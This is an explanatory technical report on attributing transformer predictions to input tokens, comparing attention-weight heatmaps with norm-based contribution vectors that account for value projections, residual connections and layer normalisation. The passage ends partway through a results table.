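# Attributing transformer predictions to input tokens with attention vectors and feed-forward blocks

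## What an attention heatmap shows and what it leaves out

A transformer is the neural network behind most current language models, including BERT, GPT and Llama. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a prediction from them, such as a label for the text or the next token. Token attribution estimates how much each input token contributed to that prediction. Someone who maintains a sentiment classifier might want to know whether it marked a film review as negative because of the word "dull" or because of the director's name.

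For some years, the usual way to attribute a transformer's prediction to its input tokens was to draw a heatmap of its attention weights. Every layer computes these weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, for pairs of tokens, and the heatmap shows them as a shaded grid. Drawing it takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the weights anyway. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and suggested, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret.

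Attention weights are an intermediate quantity, and the model does a good deal more to the tokens after computing them. From 2020 onwards, researchers developed methods that instead split the output of attention into one vector per input token, which this report calls a contribution vector, and carry those vectors through the rest of the network.

### Inside one layer

Each token enters a layer as a row vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. A text with $n$ tokens has vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The layer replaces each $x_i$ with a new vector $y_i$ of the same length, mixing in information from other positions.

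The mixing happens in attention heads, several of which work side by side. Head $h$ multiplies the incoming vectors by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value for each position (many implementations also add a bias to each):

$$q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h, \qquad k_j^h = x_j W_K^h, \qquad v_j^h = x_j W_V^h$$

To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of query $i$ with the key of every position $j$ and divides it by the square root of the key length $d_k$. A softmax then turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1:

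$$\alpha_{i,j}^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^h}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The attention weight is $\alpha_{i,j}^h$. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets it to zero for every position $j$ after $i$.

Next the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. The layer joins the results of all $H$ heads end to end and multiplies them by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Leaving out biases, the output of multi-head attention at position $i$ is

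$$\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) = \Big[\textstyle\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^1 v_j^1,\; \dots,\; \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^H v_j^H\Big]\, W_O$$

The original base model had eight heads with value vectors of 64 numbers each, so the joined vector again had 512.

A residual connection then adds the layer's input $x_i$ to this output, so that the old representation survives alongside the new material. Layer normalisation rescales a vector by its own spread:

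$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(z)$ and $s(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Llama-class models use a variant, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and has no $\beta$.

The last component is a two-layer feed-forward network, which works on each position separately:

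$$\mathrm{FF}(z) = g(zW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

The function $g$ is nonlinear. In the original model it set negative numbers to zero. This network, together with its own residual connection and normalisation, forms the feed-forward block. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the block contains about two thirds of a layer's parameters in typical models such as BERT and GPT.

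Models differ in where they place the normalisation. BERT follows the original design, called Post-LN, and normalises after each residual addition:

$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}_1\big(x_i + \mathrm{ATTN}(x_i)\big), \qquad y_i = \mathrm{LN}_2\big(z_i + \mathrm{FF}(z_i)\big)$$

GPT-2 uses Pre-LN, which normalises the input of each component and leaves the residual path alone:

$$z_i = x_i + \mathrm{ATTN}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(x_i)\big), \qquad y_i = z_i + \mathrm{FF}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(z_i)\big)$$

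In a Pre-LN layer, therefore, the queries, keys and values come from the normalised vectors.

After the last layer, a BERT classifier usually takes the vector of a special token at the start of the text, and a small classification head turns it into one score per class. A text generator multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits, and a softmax converts them into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller technical introduction to text-generating models.

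### How much of the layer the heatmap covers

A raw-attention heatmap shows only the attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$. Row $i$ is the position being updated, column $j$ is the position that supplies the value vector, and the shade of each cell is the weight. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 heatmaps for a single text, so people tend to pick one head or average over many.

| Step | What it does to a token's share | In the heatmap? |
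|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Set the weight on each value vector | Yes |
| Value vectors and output projection | Determine the vector that the weight multiplies | No |
| Combination of heads | Adds outputs of different size and direction | Only as separate grids or a plain average |
| Residual connection | Carries position $i$'s own vector past attention | No |
| Normalisation | Rescales the sum, entry by entry | No |
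| Feed-forward network | Transforms the mixture nonlinearly | No |
| Classification head or next-token logits | Turns the final vector into scores for the possible answers | No |

An attention heatmap shows the attention weights but leaves out the transformed vectors that they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the output of attention depends on both. Suppose that a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 and a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. The first token's cell in the heatmap is dark and the second's is pale, but the first token adds a vector of length 0.009 and the second adds one of length 0.5. Norm-based analysis, which scores a token by the length of the vector it adds, grew out of this observation.

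Averaging over heads has a similar defect, since a head whose output is close to zero counts as much as one that dominates the sum. The diagonal of the heatmap also omits the residual connection, which adds $x_i$ to the result at full strength even if position $i$ puts no weight on itself in a given head.

The feed-forward network can change how much each token contributes to a position, and an attention heatmap leaves this out. The network never moves information between positions, but its input is already a mixture of many tokens, and a nonlinear function can amplify one token's contribution and suppress another's.

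### Two questions that are easy to confuse

How much of token $j$ enters the representation at position $i$ is a different question from how much token $j$ changes the prediction. Someone who concludes from a dark cell that "the model relied on this word" confuses the two.

The score, or logit, for any one class depends on a particular combination of a representation's hundreds of dimensions, so a token can add a long vector to the representation and barely change the score. A token can also lower the score, as "not" might do in "not bad", but an attention weight is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Even a method that fully accounted for the contents of a representation would need a further step to explain the logit.

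Both questions are harder to answer in deeper layers. In the first layer, the vector at position $j$ represents only token $j$ and its place in the sequence. A few layers later, the vector at that position mixes information from many tokens, and a large attention weight on it applies to the whole mixture. A heatmap of layer 8 still labels each position with its original word, so readers can mistake a weight on the mixture for a weight on that word.

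The standard for judging a heatmap is faithfulness, which is how well the attribution scores reflect what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagined a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, since sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

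Researchers most often measure faithfulness by masking the highest-scored tokens in growing numbers and recording how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The average drop is the AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), and token scores with a higher AOPC count as more faithful.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention heatmaps became serious in 2019, but they concerned models other than transformers. Most of these models were recurrent networks that processed a text token by token and then averaged the resulting vectors with an attention layer.

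Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran two kinds of experiment on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. The first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient of the output with respect to the word. With a recurrent encoder, the average rank correlation with gradients was below 0.5 on every dataset and about zero on one question-answering task. With an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.79.

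In their other, better-known experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). They often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", and the output was 0.01 in both cases. They argued that if both heatmaps are equally consistent with the prediction, neither explains it. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention weights did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words determined them.

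*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer itself, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. In the main models, which attended over the sentences of a document, Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed. It changed in roughly 9 to 14% of test cases across four datasets, compared with 2 to 5% when they did the same to a randomly chosen sentence. The weights therefore carried some information, but the models usually made the same decision without the top-weighted sentence.

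Serrano and Smith then removed items one by one until the decision flipped. For every model with an encoder, the cases where ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention were at least 1.6 times as common as the reverse. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They took this to suggest that recurrent encoders spread a word's signal over many positions, so the weight on a position no longer corresponds neatly to the word there. This probably matters most for transformers, where every layer also spreads signals across positions.

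The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had cut the weights loose from the mechanism that computes them and had picked new ones separately for each text, which leaves far too much freedom. They also held that an explanation need not be the only one. Four tests backed this up:

- They froze the attention weights to be uniform. On two news datasets the models performed almost as well as before (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.960 against 0.964 on one), so those datasets could not settle anything about attention.
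- They retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For some diabetes cases they varied a lot, which makes the substitute weights there less impressive.
- They fed the trained weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews it reached an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.863 with uniform weights.
- They trained an entire rival model to match the original predictions with different attention. Such models exist, but their weights diverged less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found, and as guides for the simpler network they mostly did badly (0.700 on film reviews).

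In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation experiments as convincing. They also confirmed that alternative attention patterns can be found for some tasks, and warned researchers against treating the weights as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. But they undermined the inference that attention weights are meaningless if other weights would have given the same answer. Serrano and Smith's ranking result does not depend on that inference, although they too overrode the weights of a trained model.

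The 2019 experiments don't settle whether a transformer's heatmap can be read as an attribution. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions to recurrent encoders, and Serrano and Smith listed multi-head attention and self-attention among the things they had not tested. The table above is a better argument against that reading, because it follows from the layer's equations and doesn't depend on the experiments' results.

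*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, though it also checks how predictions change without the top-scored sentences. Other recent work treats attention scores more cautiously. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes produce a word that the prompt forbids. In the range where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the prompt was nearly the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it complied (0.012), and the weight on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

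## Splitting multi-head attention into one vector per token

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues rewrote the formula for multi-head attention so that each token's contribution to the output appears as a separate vector. The rewriting is exact and uses only the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication.

### The derivation

The output projection $W_O$ has $H$ groups of rows, one for each head's part of the joined vector. Call these blocks $W_O^1, \dots, W_O^H$. Multiplying the joined vector by the whole matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's part by its own block and adding up the products:

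$$\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) = \sum_h \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^h v_j^h\Big) W_O^h$$

Each head therefore adds a full-length vector of $d$ numbers to the layer's output, independently of the other heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same step to examine heads one at a time.

The block can also move inside the inner sum, where it multiplies each value vector directly. Write $f^h$ for the two projections together, including the value bias:

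$$f^h(x) = (xW_V^h + b_V^h)\,W_O^h$$

The attention output then becomes a sum over tokens and heads:

$$\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) = \sum_j c_{i,j}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_h \alpha_{i,j}^h f^h(x_j)$$

The vector $c_{i,j}$ is token $j$'s contribution vector at position $i$. Models that add a bias $b_O$ after the output projection have an extra term that isn't attributed to any token. Kobayashi and colleagues left it out because it is the same at every position. The value bias stays inside $f^h$, so each token receives a share of it proportional to its attention weight.

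The split is exact because the softmax, the only nonlinear operation in attention, produces only the weights. Once computed, the weights are plain numbers, and the rest is multiplication by fixed matrices and addition. But a different word at position $j$ would also have changed the queries and keys, and therefore the weights on other tokens. The split ignores that influence. Whether an attribution may ignore it must be decided in the later step, which turns the vectors into a prediction score.

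In newer models that use grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) shows that the sum over heads still holds, because each head keeps its own queries and its own block of $W_O$. Setting one head's output to zero removes that head's term without changing the other terms in that layer.

### Why length replaces the weight

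Because an attention weight is never negative, the length of a weighted vector is the weight times the length of the transformed vector:

$$\|\alpha_{i,j}^h f^h(x_j)\| = \alpha_{i,j}^h \, \|f^h(x_j)\|$$

The weights alone would rank the tokens correctly if all the transformed vectors had about the same length, and norm-based analysis drops that assumption.

For example, a text might have two tokens, A and B, in a model with two-dimensional vectors. For the attention output at position B, head 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. The transformed vectors are $(0.5, 0)$ for A and $(0, 3)$ for B, so A adds $(0.4, 0)$ to the output and B adds $(0, 0.6)$. A has four times B's weight in the heatmap of head 1, but the vector B adds is longer, with a length of 0.6 compared with 0.4 for A's.

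The second factor matters more when the lengths vary more. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, in BERT-base, the standard deviation of $\|f^h(x)\|$ within a head was on average 22% of its mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The lengths of the incoming vectors $x$ varied by only 12%, so most of the variation comes from the projections, which stretch some directions much more than others.

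A gradient taken inside the attention sum likewise gives the weight but not the length of the vector it multiplies, because the derivative of $b = ka$ with respect to $a$ is $k$, however large or small $a$ is. Kobayashi and colleagues also compared their method with the "effective attention" of Brunner and colleagues (2020), which removes the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. Short texts have no such part, so the corrected weights equal the raw ones and still leave out the vectors' lengths.

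Length is only one way to turn a vector into a number, and the methods that add the residual connection sometimes use others.

### Special tokens in BERT

BERT places a separator token after each segment of its input. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these separators. If the model spread its attention evenly, two separators in a text of 128 tokens would receive only about 1/64 of it.

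Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to a separator when its function does not apply, and they called this a "no-op". In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to a separator. Gradients supported this explanation, since from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention weight on a separator had very little effect on BERT's masked-word predictions. They doubted that the separators were collecting a summary of their segment for other positions to read, because in these heads more than 90% of the separators' own attention went to separators, which left little for the words they would have to summarise.

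The attention weights alone could not explain how this works, because a weight of 0.5 brings in half of a vector, however long or short that vector is. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on Clark's Wikipedia data, 992 sequences of two paragraphs each, and recorded both the weights and the lengths of the weighted vectors in all 144 heads. The special tokens and punctuation again stood out by weight, but their contributions were generally small when measured by length.

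This happened because the two factors offset each other. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69. It was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. So BERT can place a heavy weight on a separator and still add almost nothing, as the no-op hypothesis required. This also explains the small gradients, since changing the weight on a near-zero vector barely changes the sum.

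Common words showed a milder version of the effect. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data and averaged the measurements over all heads. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.06 for attention weights. Excluding special tokens and punctuation changed these correlations to 0.69 and 0.28, so attention weights also tend to be smaller for common words, but the tendency is much weaker than for vector lengths.

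### Attention sinks in newer models

In text-generating models, the first token plays a role similar to the separator's. Most heads put a large weight on it whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this test on texts of 64 tokens. The first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its representation in the residual stream was far longer. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports a similar pattern in one head of Llama 3.1-8B, where the start token had the shortest value vector, delimiters had somewhat longer ones and meaningful words had the longest.

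Both works measured the length of the value vector before the output projection, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues included the projection. Doubling every value in a head and halving its block of $W_O$ would double the measured value lengths without changing the model's behaviour or the length of $f^h(x)$. The length of $f^h(x)$ is therefore safer to compare across heads.

A sink with a short value vector has little influence on the head's output, but one with a long value vector can dominate it at many positions (*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026). Deleting the first column of the heatmap to remove sinks would therefore be a mistake, and the length of the value vector has to be computed in each case.

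In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared vector lengths with attention weights as ways to find inactive heads. They used 12 scores to pick out heads that seemed inactive in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, then set those heads' outputs to zero while the model answered MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When they chose heads by their weight on the first token, they could remove 4.6% of heads on average and keep accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. With the best of the other scores for each model, they could remove 12.2%. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the figures were 1.5% and 19.5%. The average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer was the best score for 8 of the 14 models.

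The averages make the alternatives look somewhat better than they are, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the best of eleven scores for each model with first-token weight alone. First-token weight still won narrowly in three models. The experiment also tested whole heads, not tokens. But it is direct evidence that the length of a head's output carries information about the head's effect on the model that the attention weights don't contain.

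A short vector can still matter. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, audio and text. They argue that the sink's value vector acts as a shared bias, because almost every position adds some of it in the same direction. They also removed heads with similarly strong sinks one at a time. Removing one head raised performance on an audio-visual hallucination test by 1.4%, while removing another lowered it by 3.9%.

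That ablation does not isolate the sink, because removing a head also removes what it adds from every other token. A more direct test turned the head outputs at other positions towards the sink's direction, and scores on the same benchmark rose by less than one point. The evidence for a useful shared bias is therefore modest, but it is enough to caution against treating a token as irrelevant because its vector has a small norm, since later layers can respond strongly to a short vector that points in the right direction.

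### Word alignments from a translation model

In their other experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues could check their results against an external standard. They trained transformers to translate German into English and tried to recover which German word corresponds to which English word. The part of a translation model that generates the English text attends to the vectors of the German words, so one can align each English word with the German word that has the largest weight or the longest weighted vector.

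They fed the model the reference translation instead of letting it write its own, then scored the extracted pairs against alignments made by people, using the alignment error rate (lower is better). The models had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with four heads per layer. The results are averages over five training runs.

At each step the model reads one English word and predicts the next, so its attention to the German words can be matched to either one. If it has just read "a" and is about to write "student", a strong link to "ein" matches the input word and a strong link to "Schüler" matches the output word. Links in early layers mostly matched the input word, while those in late layers mostly matched the output word.

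| Alignment error rate (%) | With the output word | With the input word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Norms, layer with the longest vectors on average | 83.0 | 25.0 |

Norms gave better alignments than weights in every like-for-like comparison, again mainly because of a special token. The heads often put heavy weight on the marker that ends the German sentence, but the marker's transformed vector was short, so using norms removed many false links. A rerun with eight heads per layer gave the same ranking. In the best layer, when aligned with the input word, the scores were 38.7 for weights and 26.3 for norms.

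The low error of 25.0 is only partly due to the norms. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used the same kind of model and reported an error of 53.4 when averaging the final layer's attention weights over heads. Choosing a better layer and aligning with the input word reduced the error to 29.8 using weights alone, and switching to norms reduced it by about another five points.

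The norms' 25.0 is better than the 36.4 that the 2019 work reached with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, but the two scores are for different tasks. SmoothGrad explained the output word, and on that task the norm-based method's best layer scored 41.4, worse than SmoothGrad's 36.4. The norms' 25.0 also beats the dedicated alignment program fast_align (28.4), but not GIZA++ (21.0), another such program.

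The method also requires choosing a layer. For the input word, the layer with the longest vectors worked best, so a user could find it without human alignments. For the output word, choosing the layer this way gave an error of 83.0, and Kobayashi and colleagues did not explain why.

Agreement with human alignments does not establish faithfulness either, since a translation model might use context that no human annotator would link to the word. The experiment does establish that the attention layer had a good deal of orderly structure that the heatmap did not show, and that including the lengths revealed part of it.

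### Combining the heads

For a single head there is only one length per token. For a whole layer, one can either add up the lengths from all heads or add the vectors first and take the length of the result:

$$S_{i,j} = \sum_h \|\alpha_{i,j}^h f^h(x_j)\|, \qquad N_{i,j} = \Big\|\sum_h \alpha_{i,j}^h f^h(x_j)\Big\| = \|c_{i,j}\|$$

$N_{i,j}$ never exceeds $S_{i,j}$. The two are equal if all the heads' vectors for the token point in the same direction, and $N_{i,j}$ shrinks as the vectors cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues used $N$ for the layer-level alignments above.

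The two-token example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose head 2 puts a weight of 0.5 on each token, A adds $(0.2, 0)$, and B adds $(0, -0.4)$.

| At position B | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: weight and vector | 0.8, $(0.4, 0)$ | 0.2, $(0, 0.6)$ |
| Head 2: weight and vector | 0.5, $(0.2, 0)$ | 0.5, $(0, -0.4)$ |
| Mean weight | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Sum of lengths, $S$ | 0.6 | 1.0 |
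| Summed vector, $c$ | $(0.6, 0)$ | $(0, 0.2)$ |
| Length of summed vector, $N$ | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A is ahead by mean weight, B is ahead by summed lengths, and A is ahead by three to one by the length of the summed vector. The first and last measures agree by accident. If B's vector in head 2 were $(0, 0.4)$ instead, the weights would not change, but B's summed vector would have a length of 1.0.

Heads in trained models do oppose each other in this way. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used prompts that contradict a known fact and measured how much each head shifted the model towards the true answer or the false one in the prompt. The most active heads all attended mainly to the false answer, but two heads in layer 10 pushed strongly towards it while another in that layer pushed towards the true answer, supplying about a third of all the opposition in the network. The heatmaps of these three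 heads would look much alike. This cancellation applies to the choice between the two answers, and the heads' vectors may still differ in other directions.

Whether a head supports or opposes the correct answer can depend on the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied models that infer a task from examples in the prompt, and separated heads that support the correct answer from heads that oppose it. For one opposing head, shuffling the value vectors among the source positions while holding the attention weights fixed reduced its opposition on two rule-based tasks. On antonyms, removing the same head lowered the correct answer's score, so the head had been helping on that task.

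Attribution through a whole layer should sum the vectors first and then measure the length of the result. The rest of the network receives only the sum, so $S$ counts components that have cancelled out and that no later component can use. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* gives another reason to sum first. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences with a known solution, the task determined only the heads' combined contribution, and how the heads divided the work could vary. A score that depends on this division may therefore reflect chance differences in training.

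Summing the vectors before measuring their lengths can change conclusions about a whole layer as well as the ranking of its tokens. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated what share of the attention output at a position in BERT-base comes from other positions. The estimate was 97.1% using averaged attention weights and 85.2% using the lengths of the summed vectors.

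The per-head lengths remain the right tool for studying a single head, such as finding out what it copies or whether it is safe to remove. In the example, removing head 2 would leave A with $(0.4, 0)$ and B with $(0, 0.6)$, making B the larger contributor. The summed vectors alone don't reveal this reversal. A large gap between $S$ and $N$ for a token is a sign that its heads are cancelling each other and are worth examining separately.

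The layer-level version needs more memory. For one head, storing the weights and one length per token is enough. Computing $N$ requires the vectors themselves, which for a 128-token text in BERT-base means $128 \times 128 \times 768$ numbers per layer, or about 12.6 million, even after summing over heads. This count grows with the square of the number of tokens. The later steps also need these vectors, because a vector's direction determines how the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network will act on it, and its length does not include that direction.

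## Adding the residual connection, normalisation and biases

The contribution vectors $c_{i,j}$ add up to the attention output. The layer then adds the input vector at position $i$ to this output and, in a BERT-style layer, normalises the sum. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that both steps can be split exactly by token.

### The residual connection

The residual connection adds $x_i$, which comes from position $i$ itself, so it belongs in that position's own contribution:

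$$u_{i,j} = \begin{cases} c_{i,j} + x_i & \text{if } j = i \\ c_{i,j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Apart from the output bias, these parts add up to $u_i = x_i + \mathrm{ATTN}(x_i)$. As with the heads, length has to be measured after summing the vectors, because what position $i$ receives from itself through attention may partly cancel $x_i$.

In the running example, attention gave position B the vector $(0.6, 0)$ from A and $(0, 0.2)$ from B. Suppose B's incoming vector was $(0, 1)$. The residual connection adds it to B's contribution, which becomes $(0, 1.2)$, and leaves A's at $(0.6, 0)$. A's contribution goes from three times as long as B's to half as long.

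### Splitting layer normalisation

The mean that layer normalisation subtracts is easy to split, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means:

$$m(u_i) = \sum_j m(u_{i,j})$$

Each part can therefore lose its own mean. Standard deviations don't add up in this way, so every part has to be divided by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Multiplying by the learned weights $\gamma$ then works entry by entry on each part:

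$$\mathrm{LN}(u_i) = \sum_j g_i(u_{i,j}) + \beta, \qquad g_i(u_{i,j}) = \frac{u_{i,j} - m(u_{i,j})}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma$$

RMSNorm is simpler to split. It divides by the root mean square of the entries, so each part only needs multiplying by the same factors:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(u_i) = \sum_j \frac{u_{i,j}}{\mathrm{RMS}(u_i)} \odot \gamma$$

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, use this version to split the representations of Llama and Qwen2 models.

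The running example leaves out normalisation because layer normalisation turns any two-number vector with unequal entries into $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ before the learned weights apply. RMSNorm is more informative. The sum of the two contributions is $(0.6, 1.2)$, with a root mean square of 0.95. If both learned weights are 1, A's part becomes $(0.63, 0)$ and B's becomes $(0, 1.26)$, so B's is still twice as long. If the learned weights are 2 and 0.5, A's part becomes $(1.26, 0)$ and B's becomes $(0, 0.63)$. The learned weights in normalisation can therefore reverse a ranking.

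The split holds the divisor constant, even though every token affects it. Without A's part, the root mean square of the remainder would be 0.85, and with learned weights of 1, B's part would have a length of 1.41 instead of 1.26. A's presence shortens B's part by about a tenth, and the split assigns this effect to neither token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure for the Llama architecture, with the RMSNorm factors stored during the model's ordinary run and reused for each head's contribution.

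In a Pre-LN model, normalisation comes before attention, so the split applies to the vectors entering attention. The vector on the residual path is not rescaled, and *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that it tends to grow from layer to layer. An attention output of a given length therefore makes up a smaller share of the total in later layers. The original derivations covered only BERT-style masked language models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalents for Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

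OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 instead normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual path. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that when the split into heads ignored this normalisation, the ratio between the summed parts and the original was 3.05 rather than the expected 1. Including the normalisation brought it to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 needed no such correction and gave 1.0008. Adding up the parts and comparing the sum with the model's own vector is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

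### How much attention mixes tokens

Kobayashi and colleagues used the split to estimate how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. They summed the parts from all other positions and compared the length of that sum with the length of the position's own part:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} g_i(u_{i,j})\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} g_i(u_{i,j})\big\| + \|g_i(u_{i,i})\|}$$

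This is the context-mixing ratio. At position B in the running example, without normalisation, it is $0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2)$, or 33%. Without the residual connection it would be 75%.

| Average mixing ratio on Wikipedia text (%) | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2 | 84.4 |
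| Vector lengths with residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Vector lengths with residual and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The second row follows Abnar and Zuidema (2020), who gave attention and the residual connection equal weight. That assumption caps the ratio at 50%, and the measured averages are less than half that. Individual values in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, but the average stayed between 18.3% and 18.8% on four datasets, and 25 BERT-base models with different random starting points averaged 17.5%. Shallower models mixed more in each layer, with 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large.

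The mixing ratio is low partly because attention tends to produce short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that the value and output projections in BERT-base shrink a random vector to 0.88 of its length on average. Heavy attention weights on tokens with short vectors, such as separators, shrink the output further. The projections can't be the whole explanation, because in RoBERTa-base they lengthen a vector by a factor of 1.30, yet that model's mixing ratio is even lower. The estimate also assumes that all heads in a layer use the same attention weights, which they don't.

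Normalisation lowers the ratio a little more, probably because its learned weights favour the directions where the residual vector is large. In RoBERTa-large it made almost no difference (19.8% before and 19.7% after).

The mixing ratio did rise where one would expect BERT to need context. In the middle and later layers, it was 19 to 30% for masked words, which the model has to guess from their surroundings, compared with 15 to 20% overall. In BERT-base, common words also tended to have higher ratios than rare ones, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between rarity and mixing ratio. That pattern disappeared or reversed in the smaller BERT models.

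Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio explains why other researchers could remove many attention heads, or make their weights uniform, with little loss of performance. That is plausible, but the ratio describes a single attention block. If each of twelve blocks kept 81% of a token's own material, only about 8% would remain at the end. This calculation is crude because lengths are not true shares, but it shows that a little mixing in each layer can add up to a lot across the network.

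### The second normalisation

The attention block is only the first half of a BERT layer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the split to the residual connection and normalisation in the second half. They left out the feed-forward network's own output, because a nonlinear function does not split in the same way. With $z_{i,j} = g_i(u_{i,j})$ as token $j$'s part of the attention block's output $z_i$, its contribution to the layer's output $y_i$ is approximately

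$$y_{i,j} \approx \frac{z_{i,j} - m(z_{i,j})}{s\big(z_i + \mathrm{FF}(z_i)\big)} \odot \gamma_2$$

where $\gamma_2$ holds the learned weights of the second normalisation. The feed-forward network affects the result only through the divisor.

To see what each component added, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on film-review sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentence pairs (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). They combined the layers by multiplying their score matrices, then compared the resulting token scores with a gradient-based measure. This measure is calculated by multiplying the gradient entry by entry by the token's input vector and taking the length of the result.

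| Rank correlation with gradient scores | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention vectors only | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
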